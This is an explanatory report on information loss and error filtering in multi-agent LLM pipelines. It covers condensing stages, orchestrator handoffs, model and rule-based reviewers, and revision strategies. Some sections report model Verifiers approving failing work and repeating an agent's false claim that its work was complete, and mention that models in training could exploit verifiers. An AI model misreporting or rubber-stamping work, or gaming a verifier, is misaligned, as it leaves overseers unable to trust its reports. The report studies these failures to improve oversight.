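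Across the main tests, the average tax was 15.2 points where the first stage condensed and 3.9 points where it had to restate the problem in its own words. This comparison mixes several differences, because the condensing stages also wrote lists while the restating ones wrote prose, and some of the condensing pipelines were longer. Bu and colleagues therefore varied the two properties separately in a three-stage pipeline. To make a stage preserve more, they added a few words to its instruction, which then also asked for "every relationship stated between them". The tax for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500 was as follows:

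| What the stage keeps | Written as prose | Written as a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 points | 7.0 points |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 points | 36.5 points |

With list output, the added clause cut the tax from 36.5 points to 7.0. It lowered the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of four on GSM-Hard. In the example, the list would contain "Mara's age = 4 × Ben's age", and the next stage could solve the problem.

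Prose probably helps because it is hard to write a sentence about Mara's and Ben's ages without saying how they relate, whereas a list can give each age its own line. The effect is again largest in Gemma-3-12B. Averaged over the nine models, the tax changed by 6.3 points depending on what a stage kept and by 5.2 points depending on how the stage wrote it.

Part of the effect also comes from the phrase "numerical quantities". When Bu and colleagues reworded the three-stage pipeline without mathematical vocabulary, the condensing list's tax on MATH-500 fell by 11.5 to 35 points for all seven models that had one. In the four-stage pipeline, the same kind of rewording left the tax in place, and gemma-3-12B's tax rose from 35.5 to 45.0 points. So the clause is easy to add and worth adding, but its effect in another pipeline could be much smaller than 29.5 points. The tax is also a difference between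 two accuracies, so a fall in the tax doesn't necessarily mean an equal gain in accuracy.

### Where to show the source again

Bu and colleagues tested a pipeline in which one stage restates the problem in prose, the next condenses the restatement into a list, and the next solves the problem. The damage occurs between the condensing and solving stages. This suggests that if a budget allows only one stage to see the original problem again, it should be the solving stage rather than an early one, even though everything later inherits from the early stages.

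Re-grounding the solving stage gave higher accuracy than re-grounding the condensing stage for all seven models on both benchmarks. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, re-grounding every stage recovered 25.0 points of accuracy, and re-grounding only the solving stage recovered 23.5. Re-grounding only the condensing stage lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

The original problem added little new information for the condensing stage, which already had an adequate restatement. More importantly, the stage's instruction still required it to reduce its input to quantities and a question, so any relationship that re-grounding restored before that point was lost again at the boundary. The solving stage comes after the boundary, so it can use what it receives there.

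It is less clear why early re-grounding did worse than no repair. On MATH-500 it reduced accuracy for all seven models, by 0.5 to 7 points. Most of these differences are too small to establish for a single model, because an accuracy loss measured on 200 problems has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. But a drop in all seven models is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.016). On GSM-Hard, only three of the seven models did worse. A second version of the problem may distract a stage that doesn't need it.

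When Bu and colleagues swapped the two boundaries so that the pipeline condensed first and then restated, re-grounding the restating stage helped about as much as re-grounding the solving stage. They had predicted that the restating stage would benefit more. Either choice might work after the loss has happened because a restating stage that sees the original can put the lost relationships back into its own message.

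They also tried to find a rule that would identify the vulnerable stage from the prompts alone. The rule was that a condensed message harms a stage that may only write down an expression, but not one that may reason step by step, because that stage can work out what is missing. Before running two new pipelines, they committed to seven predictions. Four of these distinguished the rule from a simpler one based only on the type of boundary. Three of the four failed, and the other was void.

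In one of the new pipelines, re-grounding the stage that could reason freely gained 46.0 points on gemma-3-12B, compared with 9.0 for the stage that could only write an expression. The free-reasoning stage gained more on all four models, though by only half a point on phi-4. The data processing inequality makes this failure less surprising, since reasoning about a message can't restore facts it lacks. Bu and colleagues suspect that the loss shows up wherever the substantive reasoning happens, but the test can't rule out other explanations. For now, the only reliable way to find the vulnerable stage is to re-ground one stage at a time and measure the effect.

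### How far these results carry

Newer models also lost accuracy at the boundaries between the pipeline's four stages. Gemma-4-12B, which solved 86.5% of MATH-500 in a single call, lost 37.0 points there, gpt-oss-20B lost 22.5, and Granite-4.1-8B lost 10.0. All the models tested were small or medium-sized by current standards, and none was a frontier model.

The pipelines are also hand-written and deliberately strict. Each stage loses access to both the problem and all earlier outputs, and Bu and colleagues don't measure the two effects separately. Many real pipelines pass more along. Both benchmarks are mathematical. On LastLetter, the only other task that gave clean results, the tax was smaller in all four comparisons, though these covered just two models. Bu and colleagues also cite Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), who had a Claude model answer questions from four other datasets. Its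 accuracy fell from 85.6% to 81.8% when it answered each sub-question in a separate context instead of a shared one. That experiment changed the number of calls as well as what each call could see, but a loss of 3.8 points may be more realistic outside mathematics than one of 40.

Bu and colleagues registered many predictions in advance and report the failures openly, but they designed the original plan to test a different claim, that a classifier could choose which stages to re-ground. They never scored that plan's main predictions and later withdrew them. They also decided only during and after the experiment how to group the tests for statistical correction. The largest effects are far too strong for this choice to matter, but the weaker averages are less certain.

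### Chains that blur categories

A wrong answer makes failure visible in a mathematics pipeline, but in a chain that assigns labels, condensing may make different cases look alike. In *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades*, Fernandez studied this with the Collector, Evaluator and Decider chain described earlier. He used an embedding model to convert the text at each stage into a vector, which places texts with similar meanings close together. For each stage, he averaged the vectors of all claims with the same true label, such as "false" or "half-true", and measured the mean distance between these averages. If the distance shrinks from one stage to the next, the categories have become harder to tell apart, at least for the embedding model.

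The Collector's neutral report left the distance almost unchanged. The Evaluator's critical assessment reduced it by 10.3% for political fact-checking, 28.2% for film reviews and 9.1% for medical triage. The final labels clustered in the middle of the scale. In a run on 500 political claims split evenly across five labels, the Decider labeled 62.8% of them "half-true" and 28.6% "barely-true".

Fernandez then tried other Evaluators. One that passed the report on unchanged preserved the distance (0.1418, compared with 0.1415 for the original claims), so adding a stage does not in itself reduce it. Balanced assessments tend to sound alike whatever their subject, and an Evaluator that weighed arguments for and against reduced the distance by 28.3%, more than the critical one did.

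An Evaluator that looked for reasons to believe each claim increased the distance by 45%, to 0.2052, and shifted the labels towards "mostly-true" and "true". By the data processing inequality, the Evaluator's text can't hold more information about the correct label than the text it read, so the increase can't be a gain in that information. The measure therefore tracks how different the texts look to an embedding model, and a 10.3% reduction doesn't mean that 10.3% of the relevant information was lost. The Decider favoured one label, "false", even when it read the unchanged report, so compression can't be the only cause of the lopsided results.

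The samples are also small, with 50 examples in each of the three domains, and an earlier version of the paper gave much higher figures. Fernandez had used Italian prompts on English texts, and when he corrected this, the fact-checking figure fell from 41.7% to 10.3% and the triage figure from 20.0% to 9.1%. The corrected results are modest evidence that an evaluative summary can flatten differences between cases. He proposes prompting for the evidence on each side, the missing context, and the criterion that separates one label from the next, instead of for a critical evaluation. This remedy resembles the relationships clause, and he hasn't yet tested it systematically.

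### One missing field name

In most real handoffs, nobody tells the sender to leave anything out, but the sender decides what matters and is sometimes wrong. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) counted one such omission in *AppSci-Bench*, a benchmark in which models build AI agents for business tasks, such as reviewing documents for policy violations. In their own harness, an orchestrator talks to a simulated customer and delegates the programming to a coding agent, which sees only the instructions the orchestrator writes.

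The orchestrator has the name of the field in which attached documents will arrive, "file_data". In one build, Claude Opus 4.8, as the orchestrator, wrote to the coding agent that the document's text would be whatever was in the input. The program looked for fields called "content", "data" and "b64", so it never read the contract it was supposed to review, and it scored 0.37. In another build of the same task, the orchestrator mentioned that the program should decode the "file data", and the program scored 0.50.

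Srivastava and colleagues found this kind of loss in 29 of 292 builds (9.9%). All 29 were among the 126 builds for tasks with attachments (23%), and 24 of them were among the 42 builds for compliance review. Compliance programs built after such a loss averaged 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the others. Weaker models probably account for part of that difference, because they lost the field more often and tend to write worse programs anyway.

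| Model | Builds that lost the field name (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 |

Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also built the same programs in their vendors' own coding tools, where one agent both reads the specification and writes the code. None of those 54 builds failed to read attachments. The loss seems to come from the boundary between stages, though the vendors' tools differ in other ways too.

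The strongest models avoided this error entirely, but gemma-4-12B's score fell sharply in the pipeline despite being high in a single call. The orchestrator only had to "include relevant context", so a capable model could recognise that a field name mattered and pass it on, whereas an instruction to list the numerical quantities doesn't allow that choice. Better models may therefore reduce accidental omissions without reducing those that a prompt requires.

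The 9.9% is a lower limit on what the handoffs lost. Srivastava and colleagues could count field names because a program either contains the right string or doesn't. They had no comparable test for a customer's preference or a business rule that became vague as it was passed on, and a safety condition can weaken in the same way. They plan to re-ground the coding agent by giving it the specification as a file. Bu and colleagues found that re-grounding works when applied to the receiver. For exact strings, this is clearly better than asking the orchestrator to be more careful.

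### When removing data improves the answer

Many search results are irrelevant to the question, whereas a mathematics problem contains few unnecessary words. *MAIN-RAG* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses three agents to filter search results before answering. The system retrieves up to twenty documents. A Predictor answers the question from each document separately, and a Judge then checks whether the document contains specific information for the question and supports the answer. The document's score is the log-probability that the Judge outputs "yes" minus the log-probability that it outputs "no". The system drops every document that scores below the average for that question, sorts the rest from best to worst, and passes them to a Final-Predictor, which answers the question.

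Chang and colleagues compared this with the same models answering from unfiltered documents and from no documents at all:

| Accuracy (%) | No documents | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 54.8 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| Mistral 7B, PopQA | 26.2 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| Mistral 7B, ARC-Challenge | 55.5 | 57.1 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 68.4 | 73.1 | 74.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, PopQA | 29.2 | 61.8 | 64.0 |
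| Llama 3 8B, ARC-Challenge | 58.8 | 55.6 | 61.9 |

On a fourth benchmark, ASQA, which requires longer answers, the share of correct content rose by 3.3 percentage points with Mistral and 2.1 with Llama. The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 2–11%, which appears to be relative. The gains in the table range from 1.0 to 6.3 percentage points.

Llama 3's results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, show that irrelevant documents can distract a model. It scored 3.2 points lower with unfiltered documents than with no documents, even though the documents could only add information and an ideal reader would have ignored the irrelevant ones. Filtering the documents recovered this loss and raised the score another 3.1 points.

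It is less certain that removal helped on the other benchmarks, because MAIN-RAG also sorts the documents. When Chang and colleagues put the best document last instead of first, Mistral's accuracy on PopQA fell from 58.9% to 53.5%, below the unfiltered baseline. When they lowered the filtering threshold by 1.5 standard deviations, which lets most documents through, Llama's accuracy stayed at 64.0% on PopQA and rose slightly on TriviaQA, from 74.1% to 74.3%, but fell from 61.9% to 57.2% on ARC-Challenge. Sorting may account for much of the gain on the two trivia benchmarks, but removal clearly matters for Llama on the science questions in ARC-Challenge.

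The filter uses more computation than its baseline, making forty model calls before the final answer when given twenty documents. Chang and colleagues didn't test other uses of the same computation. Self-RAG, a model trained to assess the documents it retrieves, did better than the filter on ARC-Challenge, with 67.3%, but worse on the two trivia benchmarks.

MAIN-RAG avoids the kind of loss that Bu and colleagues measured because each document that passes the filter reaches the Final-Predictor in its original wording, together with the original question. The filter can still discard a useful document, and this is more likely when the search went well. The bar for passing is the average score, so some documents will usually fall below it even if all twenty are relevant.

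The reverse happens when the search goes badly. Asked for the occupation of Arcangelo Ghisleri, an Italian journalist, the system found mostly results about painters and musicians who shared his first name. Several of these results scored above the average and passed the filter. The Final-Predictor then called Ghisleri a geographer, writer and Socialist politician, which the benchmark counts as wrong.

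## How often do filters judge wrongly, and are fixed rules better than models?

To count a filter's mistakes, researchers need an independent way of deciding which items are sound. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TeamBench*, had one. They gave teams of three agents software and data tasks, graded the finished work with scripts, and compared each grade with the verdict of the agent that had reviewed the work. The reviewers approved 49.4% of the failing work and rejected 6.6% of the sound work. (Yubin Kim also led the study of scaling agent systems described earlier.)

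### Reviewers that approve too much

Each team in the experiment has a Planner, an Executor and a Verifier. The Planner reads the full requirements and sends instructions. The Executor, which gets only a short brief and those instructions, edits the files and runs commands. The Verifier reads the requirements, the finished files and the Executor's test logs, then passes or fails the work. Operating-system permissions enforce this division, so the Verifier can't change the code or run tests.

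Kim and colleagues assigned three models to the three roles in all 27 possible combinations and ran each combination three times on 25 tasks. Of these 2,025 runs, 1,083 produced both a verdict and a grade.

| Verifier | Verdicts given | Failing work approved | Sound work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 553 of 675 | 157 of 432 (36.3%) | 4 of 121 (3.3%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 331 of 675 | 140 of 233 (60.1%) | 0 of 98 (0%) |
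| Gemini 3 Flash | 199 of 675 | 87 of 113 (77.0%) | 16 of 86 (18.6%) |
| All three | 1,083 of 2,025 | 384 of 778 (49.4%) | 20 of 305 (6.6%) |

Gemini 3 Flash approved 77% of the failing work and 81% of the sound work, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two. GPT-5.4 mini, the best of the three reviewers, distinguished them far better and gave more than half of all the verdicts, so the overall rate of 49.4% is weighted towards its results. Weighting the three models equally would give 58%.

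The other 942 runs had no verdict because the software failed, the run timed out or the Verifier never finished. Kim and colleagues recalculated the rate as if the Verifier had rejected failing work in all 942, which lowers it to 22.3% (384 of 1,720). That figure describes a pipeline that blocks anything without a verdict. If the pipeline let unreviewed work through instead, 77% of the failing work would pass. How a pipeline handles missing verdicts can therefore matter more than how well the reviewer judges.

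A much smaller test shows the same problem. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) describes a system that screens for diabetes risk and uses a model to check whether medical guidelines support its claims. The check missed 4 of 20 unsupported claims. In three of those cases, the model had answered "uncertain", which the code counted as a pass.

Several features of the TeamBench experiment probably raise the share of failing work that reviewers approved. A run fails if it misses any one of its script's checks, and the tasks that the researchers wrote have a median of ten checks, so some of the approved failures were near misses. The scripts can also be wrong. On the tasks whose scripts passed an audit, the Verifiers approved 38.7% of failing work. All three models are small and had to judge code by reading it. MetaGPT's reviewers also overlooked errors until an agent ran the code.

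Kim and colleagues read the 384 wrong approvals and found that Haiku often approved without opening the Executor's evidence, while Gemini often repeated the Executor's claim that the work was complete. An audit of the grading scripts suggests that such claims can strongly influence reviewers. The same three models judged 285 runs, once with the script's verdict and once without it. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.74 when they could see the verdict and 0.07 when they couldn't. A reviewer that is shown the previous agent's opinion of its own work may therefore repeat that opinion instead of checking the work.

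People did no better in a small pilot with the same roles. In all 11 sessions with three human participants, the human Verifier approved the result, although the results met only 60% of the checks on average. Participants rarely named missed verification as a reason for failure, which Kim and colleagues contrast with the models' leniency. This is weak evidence that the participants checked well, because people who overlook an error don't know they missed it.

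### What a lenient filter does to a pipeline

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that how much bad work gets through also depends on how often the worker errs. In TeamBench, 72% of the graded runs failed, so 35% of all runs with a verdict were failures that a Verifier had approved.

The Verifiers approved 669 runs, of which 285 were sound. The review raised the share of sound runs from 28% to 43%, so most approved runs were still unsound. Rejections were much more reliable, with 394 of 414 correct. A pipeline with such a reviewer should rely on its rejections far more than on its approvals.

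Even so, a lenient filter can be worth having. By the condition in the first section, a filter with these rates does more good than harm if over 11.5% of its input is faulty, assuming that losing a good item is as bad as letting a bad one through. The danger is that later stages, or people, treat its approval as proof. Suppose the contract pipeline makes 100 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and the purchasing department normally catches half of the wrong ones. A reviewer with the TeamBench rates would pass about 10 of the wrong recommendations and 75 of the 80 sound ones. If the department then stops checking because the reviewer has approved everything it receives, about 10 wrong recommendations still get through, as many as without the reviewer, and about five sound ones are lost.

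In a separate TeamBench test with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, teams scored 5.5 points higher on average without a Verifier. Approval alone can't lower a score, so the Verifier must have lowered scores in some other way, such as by raising objections that led the Executor to break working code.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tested a stricter model reviewer on simulated customer-service cases for a retailer. The reviewer used the same model as the agent it reviewed, saw at most the last eight messages, and had no access to the customer database. It rejected 83 of 137 failed cases (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%), both higher rates than those of the TeamBench Verifiers. By the same calculation as above, more than 22% of its input must be faulty for it to reject more faulty cases than correct ones.

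*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on the verifiers used to train models, concludes that model verifiers lean towards accepting answers. In one test on mathematics problems, a model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. The paper also reports an exception, a model built to score mathematical answers, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Because not all models are lenient, an engineer has to measure both error rates for the specific reviewer a pipeline uses.

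### A check that throws away good data

Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) encountered the opposite problem in *EviSearch*. Their system reads reports of prostate cancer clinical trials and fills in a table with 133 columns, such as the number of patients in each treatment group. One agent extracts every value from the whole document, and another searches the text for them. A third agent makes its own extraction, then sees the other two agents' results and chooses the final values. A model reviewer called the attribution verifier then reads the page cited for a value, works out its own answer and compares it with the chosen value.

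In one version of the system, a value could enter the table only if the verifier's answer matched it. Of the values this rule removed, 53% were correct. The verifier had failed to find them on the page, and the system treated them as absent.

The verifier was not guessing, however. Only about 8% of the table was wrong, so if the verifier had objected at random, about 92% of the values it removed would have been correct. Its objections picked out errors quite well, but there were so few errors that it still removed more good values than bad ones. The three model reviewers can be compared on this point:

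| Reviewer | Faulty share of what it judged | Share of objections that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks (Kim and colleagues) | 72% | 95% |
| Retail cases (Zhang, Xu and Chen) | 60% | 84% |
| Clinical-trial values (Ahuja and colleagues) | about 8% | 47% |

The reviewers differ in other ways too, but much of the decline is the effect of cleaner input that the first section worked out.

Because so many of the removed values were correct, Ahuja and colleagues decided to keep in the table any value that the verifier can't reproduce and flag it for human review. The agent that chooses the final values also receives the verifier's reading and may act on it or ignore it.

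| | Reject what the verifier can't reproduce | Admit, mark and review |
|---|---|---|
| Values dropped after a failed check, share of all cells | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Share of dropped values that were correct | 53% | 50% |
| Cells corrected, share of all cells | 0.26% | 0.38% |
| Cells made wrong, share of all cells | 0.34% | 0.34% |

The new rule halved the number of dropped values, but about half of those it dropped were still correct. Ahuja and colleagues write that it corrected twice as many cells, but their reported figures are 0.38% against 0.26%, about one and a half times as many. The verifier's net effect on the table changed from a loss of 0.08% of cells to a gain of 0.04%.

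Differences this small mean little here because an audit found errors in the reference values, 0.8% of which contradict the page they cite, and because a model, Claude Opus 5, did the scoring. The evidence that fewer values were dropped is much stronger than any evidence that the table became more accurate.

Marking helps mainly by showing reviewers where to look. The review queue contains 15.6% of the cells but 40% of the errors. If a reviewer corrected every error in the queue, accuracy would rise from 91.70% to 95.22%, compared with 93.00% if the reviewer checked the same number of cells at random. Ahuja and colleagues calculated these figures without observing a reviewer, and real reviewers miss errors.

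The verifier probably contributes little to this gain, because it failed to reproduce only 1.1% of the admitted values. Most cells are in the queue because the first two agents disagreed about them. Without a human reviewer, the full system scored slightly lower than the searching agent alone, which reached 92.27%.

### Rules and models on the same items

A study of computer networks appears to show that fixed rules are better than models. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) built EvidenceNet, a system for networks in which each agent controls one router. After the agents change the configuration, the system collects observations from the routers in a dossier. It declares the change complete only if fixed rules and a model reviewer both accept the dossier.

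The test of the model reviewer used six sound dossiers and four altered versions of each. One version contained an outdated snapshot, one contained output from an undeclared command, one contained an observation that a later one contradicted, and one presented a monitoring summary as raw router output. Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, judged every dossier three times and accepted all of them each time, including the 24 altered ones. A rule-based checker accepted the six sound dossiers and rejected all 24 altered ones.

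The checker had a decisive advantage over the models because Zhang, Huang and Qiu wrote it for the four defects they had planted, while the models had no list of those defects. EvidenceNet's ordinary rules don't cover these defects and let all 24 altered dossiers through, as the design of the experiment required. So rules caught all of the defects or none of them, depending on whether their author knew what to look for. The experiment supports writing a rule for every defect that can be defined exactly, as Zhang, Huang and Qiu recommend, but it can't show that rules are better at finding unexpected defects.

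A fairer test would describe the four defects to the models in words, or have one group write the rules and another choose the defects afterwards. The sample is also effectively smaller than it looks, because the 24 dossiers come from only six situations. The network change had succeeded in all six, so the models accepted faulty evidence for a true conclusion. That is a serious mistake for a reviewer, but it is not the same as approving a broken network.

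In another part of the study, the dossiers looked satisfactory, but some observations came from the wrong router, replaced the right record or dated from before a fault. A check that read only the content accepted all 27 of these. The rules rejected all 27 because they also had a log of where and when the system had collected each observation. Adding the model reviewer to the rules changed none of the decisions.

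Tests on naturally occurring errors give more mixed results. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared experts' judgements of whether web agents had completed their tasks with those of models and of the benchmarks' own rules. None of the model judges had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each one judged successful were failures. The rules were more precise, at 83.8% according to *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), but their recall was only 55.9%, so they rejected 44% of the runs that the experts considered successful. One rule rejected a successful run because the answer wasn't exactly "Acadia National Park".

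The results behind these averages vary widely between tasks. On WorkArena, one of the benchmarks in the comparison, the rules had a precision of 100% and a recall of 91.9%, while on AssistantBench the figures were 25.0% and 12.5%. Whether rules work depends on how many acceptable forms an answer can take. Model judges can also be strict. *An Illusion of Progress?* tested one that used o4-mini and found it about as precise as the rules, with similarly low recall.

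Fixed rules have the same weakness in mathematics. *TinyV* (2025) found that rules often reject correct answers because of differences in language, format or notation. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rules make this mistake more often as the models that write the answers improve. Model verifiers were more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but a model in training could learn to exploit them. In the contract pipeline, a rule that expects "30 days" might reject "one month", and a better extractor that follows the contract's own wording might cause more of these rejections.

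The pattern reverses in *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that look for false citations. A cautious rule-based program found 82% of the false citations and wrongly flagged 5% of the real ones. Model agents allowed up to five database searches found 97% to 99%, but wrongly flagged 43% to 48%. The wrong flags were caused by the software around the model, not the model itself. The software flagged a citation if any one database had no match, and some databases failed to respond. If 2% of the citations in a document are false, about one in four of the rule-based program's flags would be correct, compared with about one in 23 of the agents' flags.

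### Maat and the false alarms that counted as successes

Elina's tests of Maat, the system that checks handoffs against a written contract, provide the most detailed record of how a rule-based filter goes wrong between agents. She built six simulated business workflows, each with 6 to 15 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of the input data was corrupt, such as an invented discount or a changed patient number. She ran 522 trials, a third without Maat, a third with Maat only flagging problems, and a third with Maat halting the workflow when it found one. A script scored each run from 0 to 7.

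The first version of the paper reported that halting improved the score in all six workflows, by 2.9% to 26.5%. It stated that a halt earned credit only if Maat had found the planted defect. But an audit after publication showed that in three workflows, the scoring code gave full marks for any halt before the final output. A filter that stopped every run at the first handoff would have got a perfect score in those three. In two others, the code counted any finding serious enough to stop the run as a match.

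Elina then rescored the saved transcripts and read all 94 halts. Maat had stopped a planted defect in 45 cases and a real, unplanted defect in 13. One halt was a legitimate request for help from an agent that couldn't determine a payout. The other 35, or 37%, were false alarms over correct work.

A single fault caused 22 of the 35 halts. Maat's circuit breaker, which reacts when an agent keeps failing, carried its state over from earlier trials. This switched the checks to their strictest level, at which every handoff needed a record of where its data came from. The check looked for that record in only one place and ignored the records agents had attached to individual fields. Eight more halts came from the legitimately empty answers mentioned earlier. In four cases, Maat compared a correct refusal to pay an insurance claim with the amount due on a valid one, and in one it treated transaction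 counts as tax rates.

| Workflow | False alarms among halts | Score change, first version | Score change, unexplained halts left out | Score change, unexplained halts as failed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, from lead to invoice | 8 of 20 | +26.5% | +29.1% | −15.9% |
| Hospital triage | 17 of 22 | +12.4% | +11.1% | −60.8% |
| Software development | 3 of 7 | +3.8% | +0.8% | −23.1% |
| Mapping a company's processes | 0 of 5 | +7.7% | +7.7% | +7.7% |
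| E-commerce agency | 1 of 18 | +10.7% | +10.6% | +8.3% |
| Health insurance | 6 of 22 | +2.9% | +19.1% | −21.1% |

An unexplained halt is one that the corrected scoring code couldn't link to a real defect. Such a halt produces no invoice or triage decision, while the same run without Maat would usually have produced one that passed most of the checks. In hospital triage, 16 of the 25 runs with Maat ended in an unexplained halt. When these runs count as failures, workflows score lower with Maat than without it in four of the six cases.

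The more favourable corrected figures leave out 39 of the 174 runs in which Maat could halt the workflow, those where it stopped without a reason that the code could confirm. They therefore show how Maat performs when it is mostly right, and for hospital triage they are based on only nine runs. The unfavourable figures slightly understate Maat's performance, because they count all 39 halts as failures, while the hand review found 35 false alarms. The main discrepancies are in software development and health insurance, where giving full marks to the five extra halts would still leave both workflows roughly 10% below their scores without Maat.

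Both sets of figures also count every justified halt as a full success. This is reasonable if the aim is to stop a wrong invoice from going out, but somebody still has to produce the right one. False alarms also made the system look cheaper to run, because a halted run makes no further model calls. In hospital triage, the reported saving in model costs fell from 49% to 21% once the unexplained halts were left out.

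Elina's review covers only the halts, so it gives no rate for the errors that Maat let through. The rules meant to catch a changed patient number and an inflated usage figure missed both in the original runs, and an agent's double counting of revenue led only to a warning.

Elina works for SynWe Group, which makes Maat, and she keeps its methods for building and evaluating rules secret as intellectual property that the company could license. Outsiders can inspect the published results but can't reproduce every decision. The audit's negative findings are more credible than the original claims because she published them even though they were so damaging to her own product. She has since corrected the faults and tested the corrections on saved outputs, but hasn't yet reported new live runs. The current version's rate of false alarms may well be far below 37%.

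People may easily mistake faults in a rule for faults in the agent. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes tests for coding agents that revive old software. The researchers found 28 faults in their own checking code, of which 24 denied credit for sound work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model. If a filter stops many runs, the team should therefore read a sample of them before concluding that the agents are unreliable.

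### What each kind of filter can and can't see

Fixed rules miss false statements that break no rule. In the contract pipeline, a rule that checks numbers wouldn't stop a summary that wrongly calls the liability terms standard for the industry. Rules can also fail where a requirement calls for judgement. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can count the days, but deciding whether a conflict is material requires judgement, and a rule that only looks for a mention of a conflict would approve disclosures that nobody has assessed.

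A model reviewer can flag that claim, but it may also accept it because it sounds plausible in a contract summary. The wrong cost figure for Boeing in the financial-report experiment passed review for the same reason. A recent experiment suggests that giving the reviewer the source and a list of specific things to compare helps.

Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, simulated a hospital department in which an agent writes summaries and status entries from patients' records. The records often contained a misleading statement, such as a letter naming the wrong side of the body. Six models each worked through 91 versions of 48 invented cases under three conditions. In the first, the system enforced only basic checks such as access permissions. In the second, the system checked every entry against 11 rules before saving it, for example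 that the cited sources existed and were current. In the third, a model also checked every entry that had passed the rules. It could read all the documents available to the agent and looked for particular errors, such as a possible finding recorded as definite.

| | Basic checks only | With rules | With rules and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one high-severity error | 19.4% | 16.7% | 13.2% |

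The rules alone reduced the rate by 2.8 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 6.1 to an increase of 0.5, so chance could explain the difference. Adding the model reduced it by another 3.5 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 6.3, so rules and models seem to catch partly different errors. Because Eminovic and colleagues didn't test the model without the rules, their results can't show which would do better alone.

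Between 64% and 68% of the entries these filters blocked would have done no harm, an even larger share of false alarms than in Maat. Yet the agents' task success rate didn't measurably fall, because the filters returned each blocked entry with a reason and the agent could revise it twice, whereas a false alarm in Maat's tests ended the run.

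## What happens after a filter finds an error?

When a filter finds an error, the pipeline can drop the item, correct it in place, return it for revision, halt the run or refer the decision to a person. Each of these responses can fail even if the filter was right.

Dropping an item works when the pipeline can do without it, as with one search result out of twenty. If the filter in the contract pipeline drops an incorrect notice period, the summary has no notice period, and a later stage may take this to mean that the company can leave at any time. Correcting the item in place avoids the gap, but the filter must then supply the right value as well as detect the wrong one. The correction also has to reach the later stages. In the financial-report experiment, agents failed to carry the right figure forward in about a third of the flagged cases.

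Returning an item to an agent for revision can correct errors that no fixed code could. But the agent may ignore the critique, replace one error with another or spoil sound work. The item may also go back to the wrong agent. If a recommendation is wrong because the extraction stage recorded thirty days instead of ninety, the recommending stage cannot remove the cause by rewriting its text. *HerAgent* (2026) describes a system that sets up software environments in blocks and saves a checkpoint after each block that works. When a block fails, the system first tries a limited number of repairs inside it. If the evidence points to an earlier block, the system rolls back to that point and discards only the later work.

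*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) proposes a fixed order in which the system retries a step, then patches it, and makes a new plan only if both fail. This prevents a trivial fault from triggering a new plan, which takes more work than a retry or a patch, but those first attempts are wasted when the plan itself is wrong. The system in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) keeps its log of failures when it replans, so the planner can avoid repeating a failed strategy. Repairs also need to be checked. *BRIDGE* (2026) accepts a repair between agents only if the missing information has arrived and no working link has broken.

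Halting prevents further damage but produces no result, and Maat also halted some runs whose work was correct. Rolling back restores the pipeline's own records but doesn't undo its effects elsewhere. If the contract pipeline has already emailed the supplier, somebody has to send a second email. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore pairs rollback with compensating actions, where these exist. A restored agent may also repeat a payment when it runs the work again. Conventional software blocks duplicates by recognising a repeated request, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that a model writes the request anew, so the second version may not match the first.

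Asking a person takes time, and the person may not answer. In the five-plane design, a deferred decision that times out can trigger a rollback. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) recommends choosing the response according to risk. A robot that fails in a simulation may try again by itself, while a real robot holding a fragile object may have to pause until a person confirms the next step.

### How much a correction adds

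As in the first section, *f* is the share of items that are false, *c* the share of those that the filter catches, and *d* the share of sound items that it rejects. If the pipeline returns rejected items for revision, two more rates matter. Let *r* be the share of caught errors that the revision repairs, and *s* the share of wrongly rejected items that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

*f* × *c* × *r* − (1 − *f*) × *d* × *s*

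Suppose 20 of 100 contract recommendations are wrong, and a reviewer rejects 15 of those and 8 of the 80 sound ones. If revision fixes 40% of the rejected wrong recommendations (six) and spoils a quarter of the rejected sound ones (two), accuracy rises from 80% to 84%.

A stricter reviewer might reject 19 of the wrong recommendations but also 24 of the correct ones. If the rates of repair and damage stayed the same, the pipeline would gain 7.6 correct recommendations and lose 6, so accuracy would rise by only 1.6 points even though the reviewer catches nearly every error. Keeping the original reviewer and doubling the repair rate to 80% would raise accuracy by 10 points.

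A revision that turns one wrong answer into another doesn't appear in the formula. It uses computation, but accuracy stays the same.

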